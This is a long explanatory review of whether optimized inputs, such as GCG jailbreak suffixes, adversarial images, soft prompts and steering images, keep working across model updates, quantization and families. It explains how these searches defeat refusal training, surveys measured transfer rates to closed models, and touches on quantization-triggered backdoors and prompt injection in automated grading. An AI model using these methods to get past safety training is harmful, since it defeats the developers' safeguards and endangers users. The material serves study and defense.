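# Do optimized inputs keep working when an AI model is updated, compressed or replaced?

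## What optimized inputs are and how they are made

An optimized input is a fixed text, image or set of numbers found by automatic search against one particular AI model to change how that model behaves. The search program tries a candidate, measures how the model responds, alters the candidate and tries again. The model itself does not change during the search. Attackers use optimized inputs to get past a model's refusals, and developers use them to improve a model's performance on a task, change its manner or protect it from hostile text.

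The model, though, is often replaced before long. Suppose a company tuned a prompt in April 2026 on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from the developer Anthropic. On September 30 Anthropic announced that it would retire the model on November 30, and it recommended Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the replacement. In its public schedule, *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises customers at least 60 days' notice, after which requests to the old model fail. OpenAI likewise warns that software built on its models "may need occasional updates to keep working". The company needs to know whether its April prompt still works on Sonnet 5.5. An attacker whose string worked on the old model has the same question, and so does a developer who uses an optimized input to protect against attacks.

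The source model is the one used in the search for an optimized input, and the target model is the one on which the input is later tried. An input transfers if it works on a target model that the search did not use. It survives if it works on a changed version of its source model.

Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, wrote down the search problem for readable prompts, and with small adjustments their formula covers the other inputs too:

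$$p^* = \arg\min_{p} \sum_{(x,y)} \ell\big(f(x;\theta,p),\,y\big)$$

Here $p$ is the input under search, $x$ a request, $y$ the response that the searcher wants, and $f$ the model. The loss $\ell$ grows as the model's output departs from $y$. The model's weights, $\theta$, are the numbers set during training. The search varies $p$ and holds $\theta$ fixed, so $p^*$ is the best input found for those weights. If $\theta$ changes, the lowest point of the sum may move, but the old input may still be close to it if the two models have enough in common.

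### Token strings

Language models process text as tokens, short pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. An optimized suffix is a string of tokens, often unreadable, that the attacker appends to a request. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known method for finding one, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG varies the suffix without changing the request, and scores each version by the probability that the model's answer opens by agreeing to the request. Zou and colleagues scored only the opening because a harmful request has many possible answers, and a model that has begun by agreeing will usually continue.

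There is no halfway point between two tokens, so the search cannot improve a string gradually. Testing every possible swap at every position would take far too long. GCG instead uses the gradient, which estimates how fast the loss would change if each token could be altered slightly, to shortlist promising swaps. Because this estimate is rough, GCG then runs the model on a sample from the shortlist, measures the true loss for each swap, keeps the best one and repeats the process. An earlier method, AutoPrompt, worked in much the same way but chose one position before each step, while GCG compares swaps across the whole suffix. Zou and colleagues found that this seemingly minor change made a large difference in their tests.

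Computing a gradient requires access to the model's weights, which researchers call white-box access. Attackers therefore search on open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, and use the results against closed services. Most suffixes come from a search on a single source model, according to *Snare* (2026), a paper on defending against them. Zou and colleagues also summed the loss over many requests and several models at once, to find a universal input, which works whatever the user asks, and to make it more likely to transfer to other models.

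A defender can run nearly the same search with the opposite goal. In *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, Zhou, Li and Wang (2024) searched for a suffix that makes a safe answer more probable. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Their program periodically picks, from a set of jailbreaks, the one that is most effective against the current suffix, then improves the suffix against it. The service operator adds the finished suffix to every request, where users can't change it.

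### Images

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. Searching over images is easier than searching over tokens because a pixel's brightness can change by small amounts. The program computes how changing each pixel would affect the loss, shifts all the pixels slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats, with no need for a shortlist. Some versions limit the total shift so that the image still looks much like the original. As with GCG, the gradient has to pass through the whole model, so the searcher needs the weights.

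Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, used this method to attack models. They gathered pairs of harmful requests and compliant answers, then adjusted one image until the model under attack gave those answers a high probability. They also distinguished universal images, which work across many requests to the same model, from transferable images, which work on models not used in the search, since an image can be universal without transferring at all.

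A search can also target a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes at each layer as it processes an input. Developers can shift a model's behavior by adding a fixed direction, called a steering vector, to its activations. This requires control of the running model, which customers of a commercial service don't have. Balakrishnan and Phute (2025), in *VISOR++*, searched instead for a steering image, a picture that produces activations close to those the steering vector would produce. They scored candidates by the distance between the two sets of activations. Anyone who can upload a picture can use the finished image, although making it requires access to the model's internals. Balakrishnan and Phute made some images that strengthen refusal and others that weaken it, so both defenders and attackers can use the technique.

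Each vision-language model resizes and rescales pictures in its own way before processing them. The standard code for this step blocks the gradient, so Balakrishnan and Phute had to rewrite it for each model. A steering image is therefore fitted to a particular model's preprocessing as well as its weights.

### Soft prompts

A language model first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers called an embedding. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) learned vectors directly instead of choosing tokens. They placed a few trainable vectors before the embedded text, froze the model, and used gradient descent to adjust these vectors until the model gave the right answers on a task. The learned vectors are called a soft prompt. The usual alternative, fine-tuning, retrains the model itself. For the largest model they used, fine-tuning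 required storing 11 billion numbers per task, compared with 20,480 for a soft prompt of five vectors.

The learned vectors need not match the embedding of any word, so a soft prompt has no text equivalent, and Lester and colleagues mostly could not interpret theirs. A suffix or a picture can be sent like any other message, but a soft prompt has to be inserted as vectors, and most public services accept only ordinary inputs. In practice, soft prompts are limited to people who run a model themselves and providers who build them in.

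Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, used the method to attack the safety training of open-weight models. They also used it to check whether models still held knowledge they had been trained to forget. One test model was a version of Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model, that other researchers had fine-tuned to forget the Harry Potter books. Optimized vectors drew out more of the supposedly deleted knowledge than direct questions did.

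In *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained five vectors to defend against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document that the model handles for a user. The training data mixed clean examples with examples containing a planted instruction, and the target output for both was the answer to the user's own request. A developer puts the vectors in front of the input when security matters and leaves them out otherwise. Chen and colleagues expect the provider to release the vectors along with the model.

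Anyone who has altered a model may have to train a new set of vectors for it. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes doing this for a Llama 3.1 model that had already been fine-tuned for the study. Each vector held 4,096 numbers to match the width of that model's embeddings, so a model with a different embedding width could not accept them.

### Readable prompts

The last kind of input looks like something a person might have written. In automatic prompt optimization, a program searches over ordinary wording for better instructions, worked examples, or both. Of the six current methods that Lesort and colleagues compared, one rewrites only the instructions, two select only the examples, and three can change either. The program usually scores a prompt by how well the model performs the task, such as the share of chess puzzles it solves. It doesn't need gradients, only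 black-box access, which means being able to send prompts and examine the answers, so the search can run directly on a closed commercial model.

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a leading method of the same name. GEPA runs the current prompt on a small batch of tasks and records the model's reasoning, outputs, scores and any written feedback, such as a compiler error. A language model then uses this record to propose a revised prompt. If the revision scores higher than its predecessor on the same batch, GEPA adds it to a pool of candidates and tests it on a larger set of tasks. GEPA picks the next prompt to revise from all the candidates that lead on at least one task, not just the one with the best average, which keeps the search from getting stuck on an early success. The resulting prompts tend to read like detailed instructions for staff. In one example, a single line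 grew into a page of advice on how to write a follow-up search query.

Agrawal and colleagues then reversed the score and used GEPA to search for a prompt that makes a model fail. The resulting prompt kept the task description intact but added irrelevant trivia, and it cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on a mathematics competition from 76% to 10%. *AEGIS* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) optimizes prompts for defense as well as attack in automated grading, where students may insert instructions to award full marks. The system alternates between evolving attack prompts and detection prompts. It scores attacks on the marks they gain and on escaping detection, and defenses on catching manipulated essays while letting honest ones through.

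### What can change under an input

"The model was updated" can mean quite different things for an input that somebody tuned on the old one:

- Further training: the developer continues the original training, on the same data or on more.
- Fine-tuning: the developer or a customer trains the finished model on a smaller dataset, to suit it to a task or to make its refusals stricter.
- Quantization: the operator stores the weights at lower numerical precision, which saves memory and computing power.
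- New preprocessing: the weights stay the same, but the operator changes how text becomes tokens, what standing text surrounds a request, or how pictures are resized.
- A new version: the developer releases a successor under the same or a similar name.
- Another family: the user moves to a model from a different developer, with a different design and different training data.

The first four keep the model within its lineage, the group of models that descend from the same trained weights or share most of their components. A new version may or may not belong to the same lineage. Developers of closed models seldom disclose whether they trained a successor from the old weights or from scratch, and readers cannot tell from the version number.

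A customer's model can also change without the customer choosing it. Providers offer dated snapshots of a model and general names that point to a current snapshot, so an input sent to a general name can reach a different model even if the customer's code stays the same. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user with software built on the August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5 mini asked what the general name would point to once OpenAI had shut that snapshot down.

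### How to measure what remains

The usual measure for attacks is the attack success rate, the share of trials in which an input produces the intended behavior. Taken alone it can mislead badly, because some models comply with many harmful requests when nobody attacks them at all. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, therefore reported the difference between the success rates with and without the optimized string. Dividing that difference on the target by the same difference on the source gives the retention:

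$$\text{Retention} = \frac{S_{\text{target}} - B_{\text{target}}}{S_{\text{source}} - B_{\text{source}}}$$

$S$ is the success rate with the input and $B$ the baseline, the rate without it.

In a hypothetical case, a suffix succeeds in 90% of trials on its source model and 40% on the updated version, and both models comply in 30% of trials without it. The suffix adds 60 percentage points on the source model but only 10 on the updated one, so its retention is 10/60, or about 17%. Comparing 40% with 90% directly would suggest that the attack kept nearly half its strength, because most of the 40% would have happened without the suffix. Schaeffer and colleagues obtained figures close to these when they tried an image on a later checkpoint of its source model.

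The same measurement problem arises in research on tampered weights. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) describes attacks that plant a bias in the model itself, which appears only after quantization. The paper measures bias as a ratio, where 1 is neutral. Under a quantization format that the attacker had not planned for, the ratio was 0.877 for a Llama model and 0.933 for a Gemma model. Comparing the ratios directly would still suggest some persistence, although both models had moved slightly past neutral in the direction opposite to the planted bias. After correction for the neutral point, persistence was zero.

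The retention formula also works for helpful inputs, with accuracy in place of attack success. A defense lowers the attacker's success rate, so both differences are negative and their ratio is still positive. Retention is negative when the input has the opposite of its intended effect on the target.

Retention is calculated by dividing by an input's effect on its source model, so it is unreliable when that effect is small. Meade and colleagues tested each string on 25 requests, and strings optimized on Llama 2 13B Chat, a well-defended model, added an average of only 4 percentage points on that same model. That is one request out of 25, and dividing by it would yield noise. A high baseline on the target model also distorts retention. If a model already complies 80% of the time, no input can add more than 20 points, so a suffix that added 60 on its source cannot score above 33%, however well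 it works. Liu and colleagues handled a similar ceiling in their grading task by dividing the marks gained by the most an essay could still have gained.

Measured success also depends on the judge used to score the answers. Some studies count any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. Schwinn and colleagues warn that this test can count nonsense as compliance and a harmful answer that includes an apology as a refusal. Meade and colleagues used a separate classifier model instead. A retention figure means little unless the same judge scored both the source and the target.

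## Why an input tuned on one model may work on another

Researchers first saw transfer in image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of categories. A change too faint for a person to notice can make a classifier mislabel a photograph, and researchers call the altered photograph an adversarial example. By 2014 they had found that an adversarial example made for one classifier often worked on another with a different design and different training data.

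### Explanations from image classifiers

One early explanation looked at gradients. Write $g_A$ for the direction in pixel space that raises the source model's error fastest, and $g_B$ for the corresponding gradient on the target. A small step of length $\varepsilon$ along $g_A$ then changes the target's loss by roughly

$$\varepsilon\,\|g_B\|\cos(g_A, g_B)$$

If the two models' gradients point the same way, the step harms the target as much as a step computed for the target would. If they are at right angles, the step does almost nothing. A typical image classifier input has about 150,000 pixel values, and two unrelated directions in a space that large are nearly always close to right angles. So if inputs regularly transfer between two models, the models have something in common. In its summary of older research, *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) likewise links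 transfer to how well a change lines up with a model's weights and to how complex the model is.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed a cause for aligned gradients in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argued that photographs contain many "non-robust features", which are patterns that really do predict the category but that a tiny change can reverse. People don't notice these features, but a classifier trained only for accuracy uses any pattern that helps. Two classifiers trained on similar photographs will probably learn many of the same non-robust features, so a change that reverses them for one will reverse them for the other.

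In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues took a standard set of small photographs in ten categories and altered each one slightly until a trained classifier put it in a wrong category. They then changed its label to match the mistake, so to a person the whole collection looked mislabeled. New classifiers trained only on this collection still labeled 43.7% of unaltered test photographs correctly, against 10% for guessing. The faint changes must therefore have carried real information about the categories. The researchers also trained five classifier designs on mislabeled pictures made with ResNet-50, a widely used classifier. ResNet-50's adversarial examples more often fooled the designs that had learned more from those pictures.

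Five designs is a small sample, and the explanation doesn't cover every case. Ilyas and colleagues themselves cited Preetum Nakkiran, who had built adversarial examples that don't transfer, and a new classifier learns nothing useful from them.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) looks for the cause in how a network stores concepts. A network often has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so it stores them as overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Because of the overlap, activating one concept slightly raises or lowers the activation of others. This interference stays small on ordinary inputs because few concepts are active at once, but an attacker can combine many small changes to the input so that their side effects add up.

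Stevinson and colleagues tested this on small artificial networks that compressed their inputs through a narrow layer. They trained copies from different random starting points and varied how strongly the inputs were correlated. With uncorrelated inputs, each copy arranged its concepts differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. That share rose to 33% when correlations partly fixed the arrangement, and to 98% when they forced nearly the same arrangement on every copy. All the networks were more than 95% accurate, so two models can perform a task about equally well and still share almost none of their weaknesses.

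The link is weaker in real classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues trained image classifiers with a narrow final layer and tested whether the overlap between categories predicted the form of an attack. The correlation was 0.89 when ten categories shared two dimensions, but only 0.16 with ten dimensions, enough for each category to have its own. They concluded that superposition is sufficient to make a model vulnerable, but not necessary.

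### How much transfers between classifiers

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than a hundred attacks and uses the same 1,000 pictures for every comparison. The figures below are the percentages of altered pictures that each model misclassified when the attack had used only ResNet-50 to find the alterations. They include any pictures that the model would have misclassified without alteration.

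| Model tested | One-step attack | Basic repeated attack | GRA, a newer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (source) | 49.2 | 99.6 | 97.5 |
| VGG-16 | 54.6 | 36.5 | 84.6 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 48.2 | 33.6 | 83.5 |
| Inception-v3 | 32.8 | 17.7 | 81.9 |
| ViT | 11.9 | 7.5 | 46.3 |
| PiT | 14.1 | 11.7 | 61.9 |
| Visformer | 18.7 | 14.4 | 72.9 |
| Swin | 19.4 | 15.7 | 70.9 |

The basic repeated attack fools its source model almost every time but averages only about 20% success on the other seven models. The one-step attack is half as successful on the source but more successful on every other model. This may be partly because a single step changes each pixel by the full permitted amount, but the pattern also resembles overfitting, in that a long search exploits details specific to the source. GRA, one of a group of attacks that change how the search calculates and uses gradients, averages about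 72% on the other models. The search method can therefore matter as much as which models are involved, and a basic method's failure to transfer is weak evidence of how a better one would perform.

Transfer also depends on the models' design. VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 are convolutional networks like ResNet-50. Wang and colleagues class the last four models as vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches. Under the basic attack, all four transformers are harder to fool than any of the convolutional networks. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports strong transfer between small and large versions of one design, such as ViT-Tiny and ViT-Base, even with ordinary training.

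Shared training data can have a similar effect. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) compares two attacks on programs that detect faked images. The success of one attack depended more on whether the source and target models shared an underlying network, while the success of the other depended more on whether they shared pretraining and training data. A low transfer rate may therefore reflect differences between the two models rather than an especially robust target.

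Training a classifier on adversarial examples, a common way to harden it against attack, can even make attacks more likely to transfer between models. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that ordinary classifiers were sensitive to almost entirely different parts of an input, whereas hardened classifiers of different designs were sensitive to similar parts. Attacks transferred better among the hardened models, where a simple attack worked about as well as one designed to transfer. Hardening removes many of the brittle patterns a model could rely on, and the patterns that remain may be much the same across models.

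### Shared inputs and private activations

These results all concern pictures, which any classifier can take as input. A soft prompt or a steering vector instead consists of numbers inserted into one model's internal workings. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* (Gupta and colleagues, first published in October 2025) builds a theory on that difference. The theory is meant to explain why adversarial pictures transfer between classifiers and optimized strings transfer between language models, but optimized images, as Schaeffer and colleagues had found, almost never transfer between vision-language models.

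Gupta and colleagues distinguish data space, the raw inputs that all models accept, from representation space, the activations peculiar to each model. They expect changes made in data space to transfer, and changes made in representation space to fail unless the two models' activations happen to be aligned. They derived this for a simple network with two stages. The network converts an input $x$ into a representation $\phi(x)$, a list of $H$ numbers, and then a set of readout weights $w$ combines those numbers into the output:

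$$f(x) = w\cdot\phi(x)$$

A second network can compute exactly the same function in a different internal code. Take any invertible matrix $Q$ and let the second network use

$$\tilde\phi(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x), \qquad \tilde w = Q^{\top}w$$

The two changes cancel, because $\tilde w\cdot\tilde\phi(x) = w^{\top}QQ^{-1}\phi(x) = f(x)$. For example, suppose each representation has two slots. The source stores the important quantity in slot one and reads it from there. The target does the same with slot two, so both networks give the same answers.

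Now change the input by $\delta$. Since the two networks give the same output for every input, they also give the same output for the altered one:

$$\tilde f(x+\delta) = f(x+\delta)$$

The change keeps its whole effect, whatever $Q$ may be. But suppose that somebody adds $\delta$ to the representation instead. The source's output becomes $f(x) + w\cdot\delta$, and the target's becomes

$$\tilde w\cdot\big(\tilde\phi(x)+\delta\big) = f(x) + w\cdot Q\delta$$

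The two effects match only if $w\cdot Q\delta = w\cdot\delta$. This holds for every $\delta$ only if $Q^{\top}w = w$, meaning the target has the same readout weights as the source. In the two-slot example, adding 1 to slot one raises the source's output but does not change the target's.

Gupta and colleagues also worked out how much of the effect is likely to remain if $Q$ is a random rotation. For a change of a given size, the one that works best on the source points along $w$. Its effect on the target, divided by its effect on the source, is

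$$R = \frac{w\cdot Qw}{\|w\|^2}$$

This is the retention formula again, with the model's output in place of a success rate. $Qw$ has the same length as $w$ but points in a random direction, so $R$ is the cosine of the angle between a fixed direction and a random one. It averages zero, and is as likely to be negative as positive. Its typical size shrinks as the representation gets wider:

$$\mathbb{E}|R| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}, \qquad \Pr\big(|R|\ge t\big) \le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{(H-1)\,t^2}{2}\right)$$

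Many language models with seven or eight billion parameters use representations of 4,096 numbers. With $H = 4096$, the mean size of $R$ is $\sqrt{2/(4096\pi)}$, or about 0.012, so the change keeps a little over 1% of its strength on average, and half the time it pushes the target the wrong way. The chance that it keeps even a tenth of its strength, in either direction, is at most $2e^{-20.475}$, which is below 3 in a billion.

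Stevinson and colleagues also proved that, in their artificial networks, if one model's internal directions are a rotation of another's, the most damaging change to the input is the same for both. An attacker who searches on either model is therefore looking for the same change.

This argument depends on where the finished change enters the model, so the search for that change may still use activations. In *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Inkawhich (2019) chose pixel changes for their effect on a classifier's internal features. The paper reported gains of more than 30% over competition-winning methods on measures of targeted attack, in which the attacker picks the wrong label in advance. The search depended on one model's representation, but it produced an image, which other classifiers can also take as input.

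### What the experiments found

Gupta and colleagues began with ten classifiers of the same design, ResNet-18. They optimized each attack on one classifier, the source, and then tried it on the others. Some attacks changed the raw picture, and others changed the activations at one layer. The picture attacks did about as well on the other classifiers as on the source, or slightly worse. The activation attacks worked on the source but failed on the other classifiers, whichever layer they changed, even though all ten classifiers shared a design.

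For language models, the researchers used soft prompts of 80 vectors, trained to make a model agree to harmful requests. These vectors fit only models of the same width, so the researchers sorted eight models, including members of the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, into three groups by width. They used a separate language model to score the answers from 1 to 5 for how helpful and harmful they were, then subtracted the target model's score without the attack. The soft prompts almost always failed on models other than the one they were trained on.

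Soft prompts did transfer consistently between closely related models. The researchers fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Llama 3 model separately on three datasets, two of ordinary instructions and one that they describe as safety data. They saved a copy every 200 steps up to 800, which gave them 13 models, counting the original. Soft prompts transferred between different stages of one training run and between runs on different data, and many were as successful on the new model as on the one they were tuned on.

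To check whether alignment between the models' activations could explain the difference, the researchers fed 100 text samples to each model. They compared the activations using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It was above 0.9 between any two of the 13 related models, but below 0.05 between independently developed models, which is close to what unrelated directions would give. Eight hundred steps is a light fine-tune, though, and the experiment doesn't establish how much training would make the activations dissimilar.

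Most vision-language models use a small network called a projector to connect a vision encoder, which turns a picture into vectors, to an existing language model. Gupta and colleagues took 16 such models and searched for text suffixes on eight pairs, each from a single family, without using any pictures. They tested each suffix on the other 14 models, which included Gemma, Mistral and Llama language models and several kinds of vision encoder. Every suffix transferred to other models, though the effect varied by target. Schaeffer and colleagues had searched for images on as many as eight models at once without finding one that transferred, so the extra source model is unlikely to explain why the text did.

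In the other experiment, Gupta and colleagues skipped the vision encoder and the projector. They optimized the vectors that the language model would normally receive from the projector, and inserted them directly. These attacks did transfer. For 100 ordinary pictures, the vectors that the projectors produced differed between every pair of models. By the last layer of the language model, however, the pictures' vectors were closely aligned again across models that shared the same underlying language model. Gupta and colleagues concluded that the projector prevents image attacks from transferring. The derivation suggests why the inserted vectors could work where pictures had failed. Transfer depends on how a model responds to a change in its input, and language models with a common origin may respond similarly to the same vectors, even if their projectors would never have produced those vectors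 from the same picture.

### Weak points in the argument

Two separately trained models differ by much more than a rotation. They start from different random weights, see data in a different order and do not compute the same function. Gupta and colleagues list this among the limits of their theory. It weakens the guarantee for inputs most, because that guarantee depends on the two networks agreeing on every possible input, including the optimized one. Real models agree mainly on ordinary inputs, and optimized inputs are seldom ordinary. Stevinson and colleagues' networks with uncorrelated data agreed on nearly all ordinary examples, but only 5% of attacks on their inputs transferred.

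In the soft-prompt experiments, success on the source model varied greatly with the random starting point, and Gupta and colleagues say this instability limits their conclusions about language models. If an attack barely works on its source model, we can learn little from its failure on others. The success among the 13 related models is more convincing, but those models are so alike in every respect that we can't single out alignment as the cause.

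The account of images is the most open to dispute. Every vision-language model accepts a picture as raw input, so by the plain definition it belongs to data space and should transfer. Gupta and colleagues instead treat it as a representation-space input in practice, because each model converts it through its own projector, whereas text enters through a shared set of discrete tokens. This interpretation doesn't follow from the derivation. Image classifiers also process pixels through their own separately trained layers, yet adversarial pictures transfer between them. Strings also transfer to some degree between language models from different families, even though those models have different vocabularies and embeddings.

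The projector cannot explain why other researchers found poor transfer of image attacks between some Chameleon models, which were built to handle pictures and text together from the start and have no such adapter. Gupta and colleagues suggest that these models also represent pictures differently from one another, but they did not measure this. A simpler explanation that would cover all of these cases is that an input transfers to the extent that two models respond similarly to that unusual kind of input. Separately trained vision-language models may not respond similarly to heavily optimized pictures.

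If that is right, text attacks should also transfer better between similar models, and there is evidence that they do. In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, Angell and colleagues (2026) tried 33 jailbreaks on 20 open-weight models. A jailbreak was more likely to transfer when it was strong on the source model and when the two models represented harmless prompts similarly. When they trained models to imitate others on harmless prompts only, the models' representations became more similar and more jailbreaks transferred. Jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character transferred far more often than those that hide the request in a cipher, which rely on the quirks of a particular model.

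The imitation experiment matters for updates because developers often train a new model partly on the output of an older one. Even if every training example is harmless, the new model may inherit some of the older model's weaknesses, which would make strings optimized on the older model more likely to work on the new one. Deliberately aligning representations carries a similar risk. *Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation* (2026) concerns models that analyze networks of linked items and map data from different fields into one common representation. That common representation provides the condition that activation attacks need to transfer.

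### Whether models grow more alike

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a common statistical picture of the world, even if one model was trained on images and another on text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Gupta and colleagues suggest that if this hypothesis is correct, a single representation-space attack might one day work on many models.

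Whether the evidence supports this depends on what researchers mean by "alike". A common measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), scores how similar every pair of inputs is within each model, then compares the two sets of scores. Another, mutual nearest-neighbor overlap, lists the inputs closest to a given input in each model and counts how many appear on both lists. Huh and colleagues fed photographs to vision models and the matching captions to language models, and found that the overlap increased with the models' capability.

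*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that large models can score as more similar by chance. The CKA score of two unrelated models rises with the width of their representations. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs that could match by chance. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the pairs of pictures and captions and measuring how much similarity remained. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbor overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models' representations are increasingly alike in which things are close to each other, but not in how close those things are.

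*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is the wrong distinction. The paper also compares the shortest tree of links that connects all the samples, which reflects how a model arranges them overall as well as in small neighborhoods. More capable models agreed more on the links, just as they had on neighbors. When the lengths of the links also had to match, agreement dropped and the trend flattened.

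Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, disputed parts of both accounts. They found that about 88% of the tree links two models shared joined an input to its nearest neighbor, so the tree mostly repeated the neighbor test. They also traced the loss of the CKA trend to the way Gröger and colleagues had corrected the best score across layers. When Shi and colleagues compared language models at a fixed layer, CKA still rose with model size after correction. As of October 2026, there was good evidence for growing agreement about neighbors, but overall convergence was an open question.

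Settling that question would not show whether soft prompts transfer. Rotating a representation leaves every distance and angle within it unchanged, so neighbors, trees and CKA don't change either. Two models could score a perfect 1 on all of these measures and still differ by the kind of random rotation that reduces a transferred vector to about 1% of its strength. Gupta and colleagues' measurements hint at this, since some of their independent models had CKA scores as high as 0.99 but cosine similarity below 0.05. The high CKA scores may be partly accidental, because they came from only 100 samples of representations thousands of numbers wide, and Gröger and colleagues found the most inflation when samples were few and representations were wide.

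Convergence would therefore help some kinds of input more than others. Strings and pictures should transfer more often between capable models, if the models also come to respond alike to unusual inputs. Soft prompts and steering vectors would still fail when copied directly, although a shared layout would make them easier to translate between models. The convergence studies can't confirm either prediction, because they used ordinary pictures and captions rather than optimized inputs. A direct test would try the same optimized inputs between pairs of increasingly large models, but Gupta and colleagues left the effect of scale to future work.

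## Optimized strings across model families

All language models take text as input, so optimized strings should transfer between models more easily than soft prompts or steering vectors. Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about how often the strings transfer.

### The 2023 results

Zou and colleagues optimized two suffixes on two sizes of Vicuna, an open chatbot trained on ChatGPT's answers. For a third suffix, they added Guanaco, another open chatbot, to the search. Each search used 25 harmful requests. They tested the suffixes with 388 other requests on the leading closed models of the time and measured the percentage each model complied with.

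| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Any of four strings | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

The last row counts an attack as successful if any of the three suffixes worked, or a fourth, longer string made by joining them. The paper's headline figures use this count, although its text gives slightly higher numbers for two of them, 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4. A single suffix succeeded much less often. The one optimized on both chatbots raised the success rate by about 46 percentage points on GPT-3.5, 21 on GPT-4 and 2 on Claude 2. PaLM 2 was scored more leniently than the other models, because the researchers took eight answers to each prompt and counted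 a success if any of them complied. With four strings, the attack had up to 32 chances per request.

Zou and colleagues suggested that the GPT models were easier to attack because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's outputs. If so, Vicuna and the GPT models were not fully independent, and the figures are a poor guide to transfer between unrelated families. Later experiments by Angell and colleagues support this explanation, since training one model to imitate another on harmless prompts made more jailbreaks transfer.

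### Thirteen open models

Meade and colleagues tested the same method on 13 open models. They optimized three suffixes on each of three groups of source models that Zou and colleagues had used, and reported the average gain over the request alone. Suffixes from two of the groups had some effect on the chatbot MPT-7B-Chat. Those from the groups made up only of Vicuna models also worked on Guanaco-7B and Koala-7B, which, like Vicuna, had learned from the answers of larger chatbots. On six other models, from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families, the average gain was close to zero. Two other search methods produced the same uneven pattern.

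The six resistant models were the only ones in the study trained for safety with preference optimization, which uses comparisons between better and worse answers. The other seven had only gone through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. But one of those seven, OpenChat-3.5-7B, also resisted transferred suffixes.

Preference-optimized models were also hard to attack directly. By the time suffixes optimized on several fine-tuned models had gained 40 points or more, those optimized on Llama 2 7B Chat and on one of the Starling models had gained nothing. Meade and colleagues also tried suffixes from 21 groups of source models, and even those from the best group had almost no effect on these two models.

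A model that refuses direct harmful requests may still be easy to attack. Meade and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 2, which has had no safety training, on answers from Llama 2 7B Chat. The resulting model refused harmful requests almost as reliably as the preference-optimized models, but an optimized suffix soon got past its refusals. A company that tests a replacement model only on harmful requests without optimized suffixes could miss this weakness.

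It is less certain that preference optimization causes the resistance. The researchers trained one small model twice on the same data, once with each method, and the two versions were about equally easy to attack. They suspect that the model or the dataset was too small for preference optimization to work properly. The developers of several resistant models had also looked for weaknesses themselves or paid others to do so, which may account for part of the difference.

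Suffixes also failed to transfer within one family, between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat. But suffixes optimized on the 13B model barely worked on that model itself, so their failure on the 7B model is weak evidence about how a working suffix would transfer.

### Why the studies disagree

Meade and colleagues repeated part of the 2023 experiment with its original settings and got similar results for Vicuna, Guanaco, MPT and GPT-3.5. They found little transfer to GPT-4 and none to Llama 2 7B Chat, for which the 2023 paper had not reported a transfer figure. They concluded that the two studies' results differ mainly because their own study covered more models. Several other experimental choices also affect the results.

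The choice of source models affects how well the strings transfer. In the 2023 table, adding Guanaco to the search raised the success rate on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6% but lowered it on GPT-4 from 34.5% to 29.1%. A different group of source models could therefore have changed which closed model looked safest.

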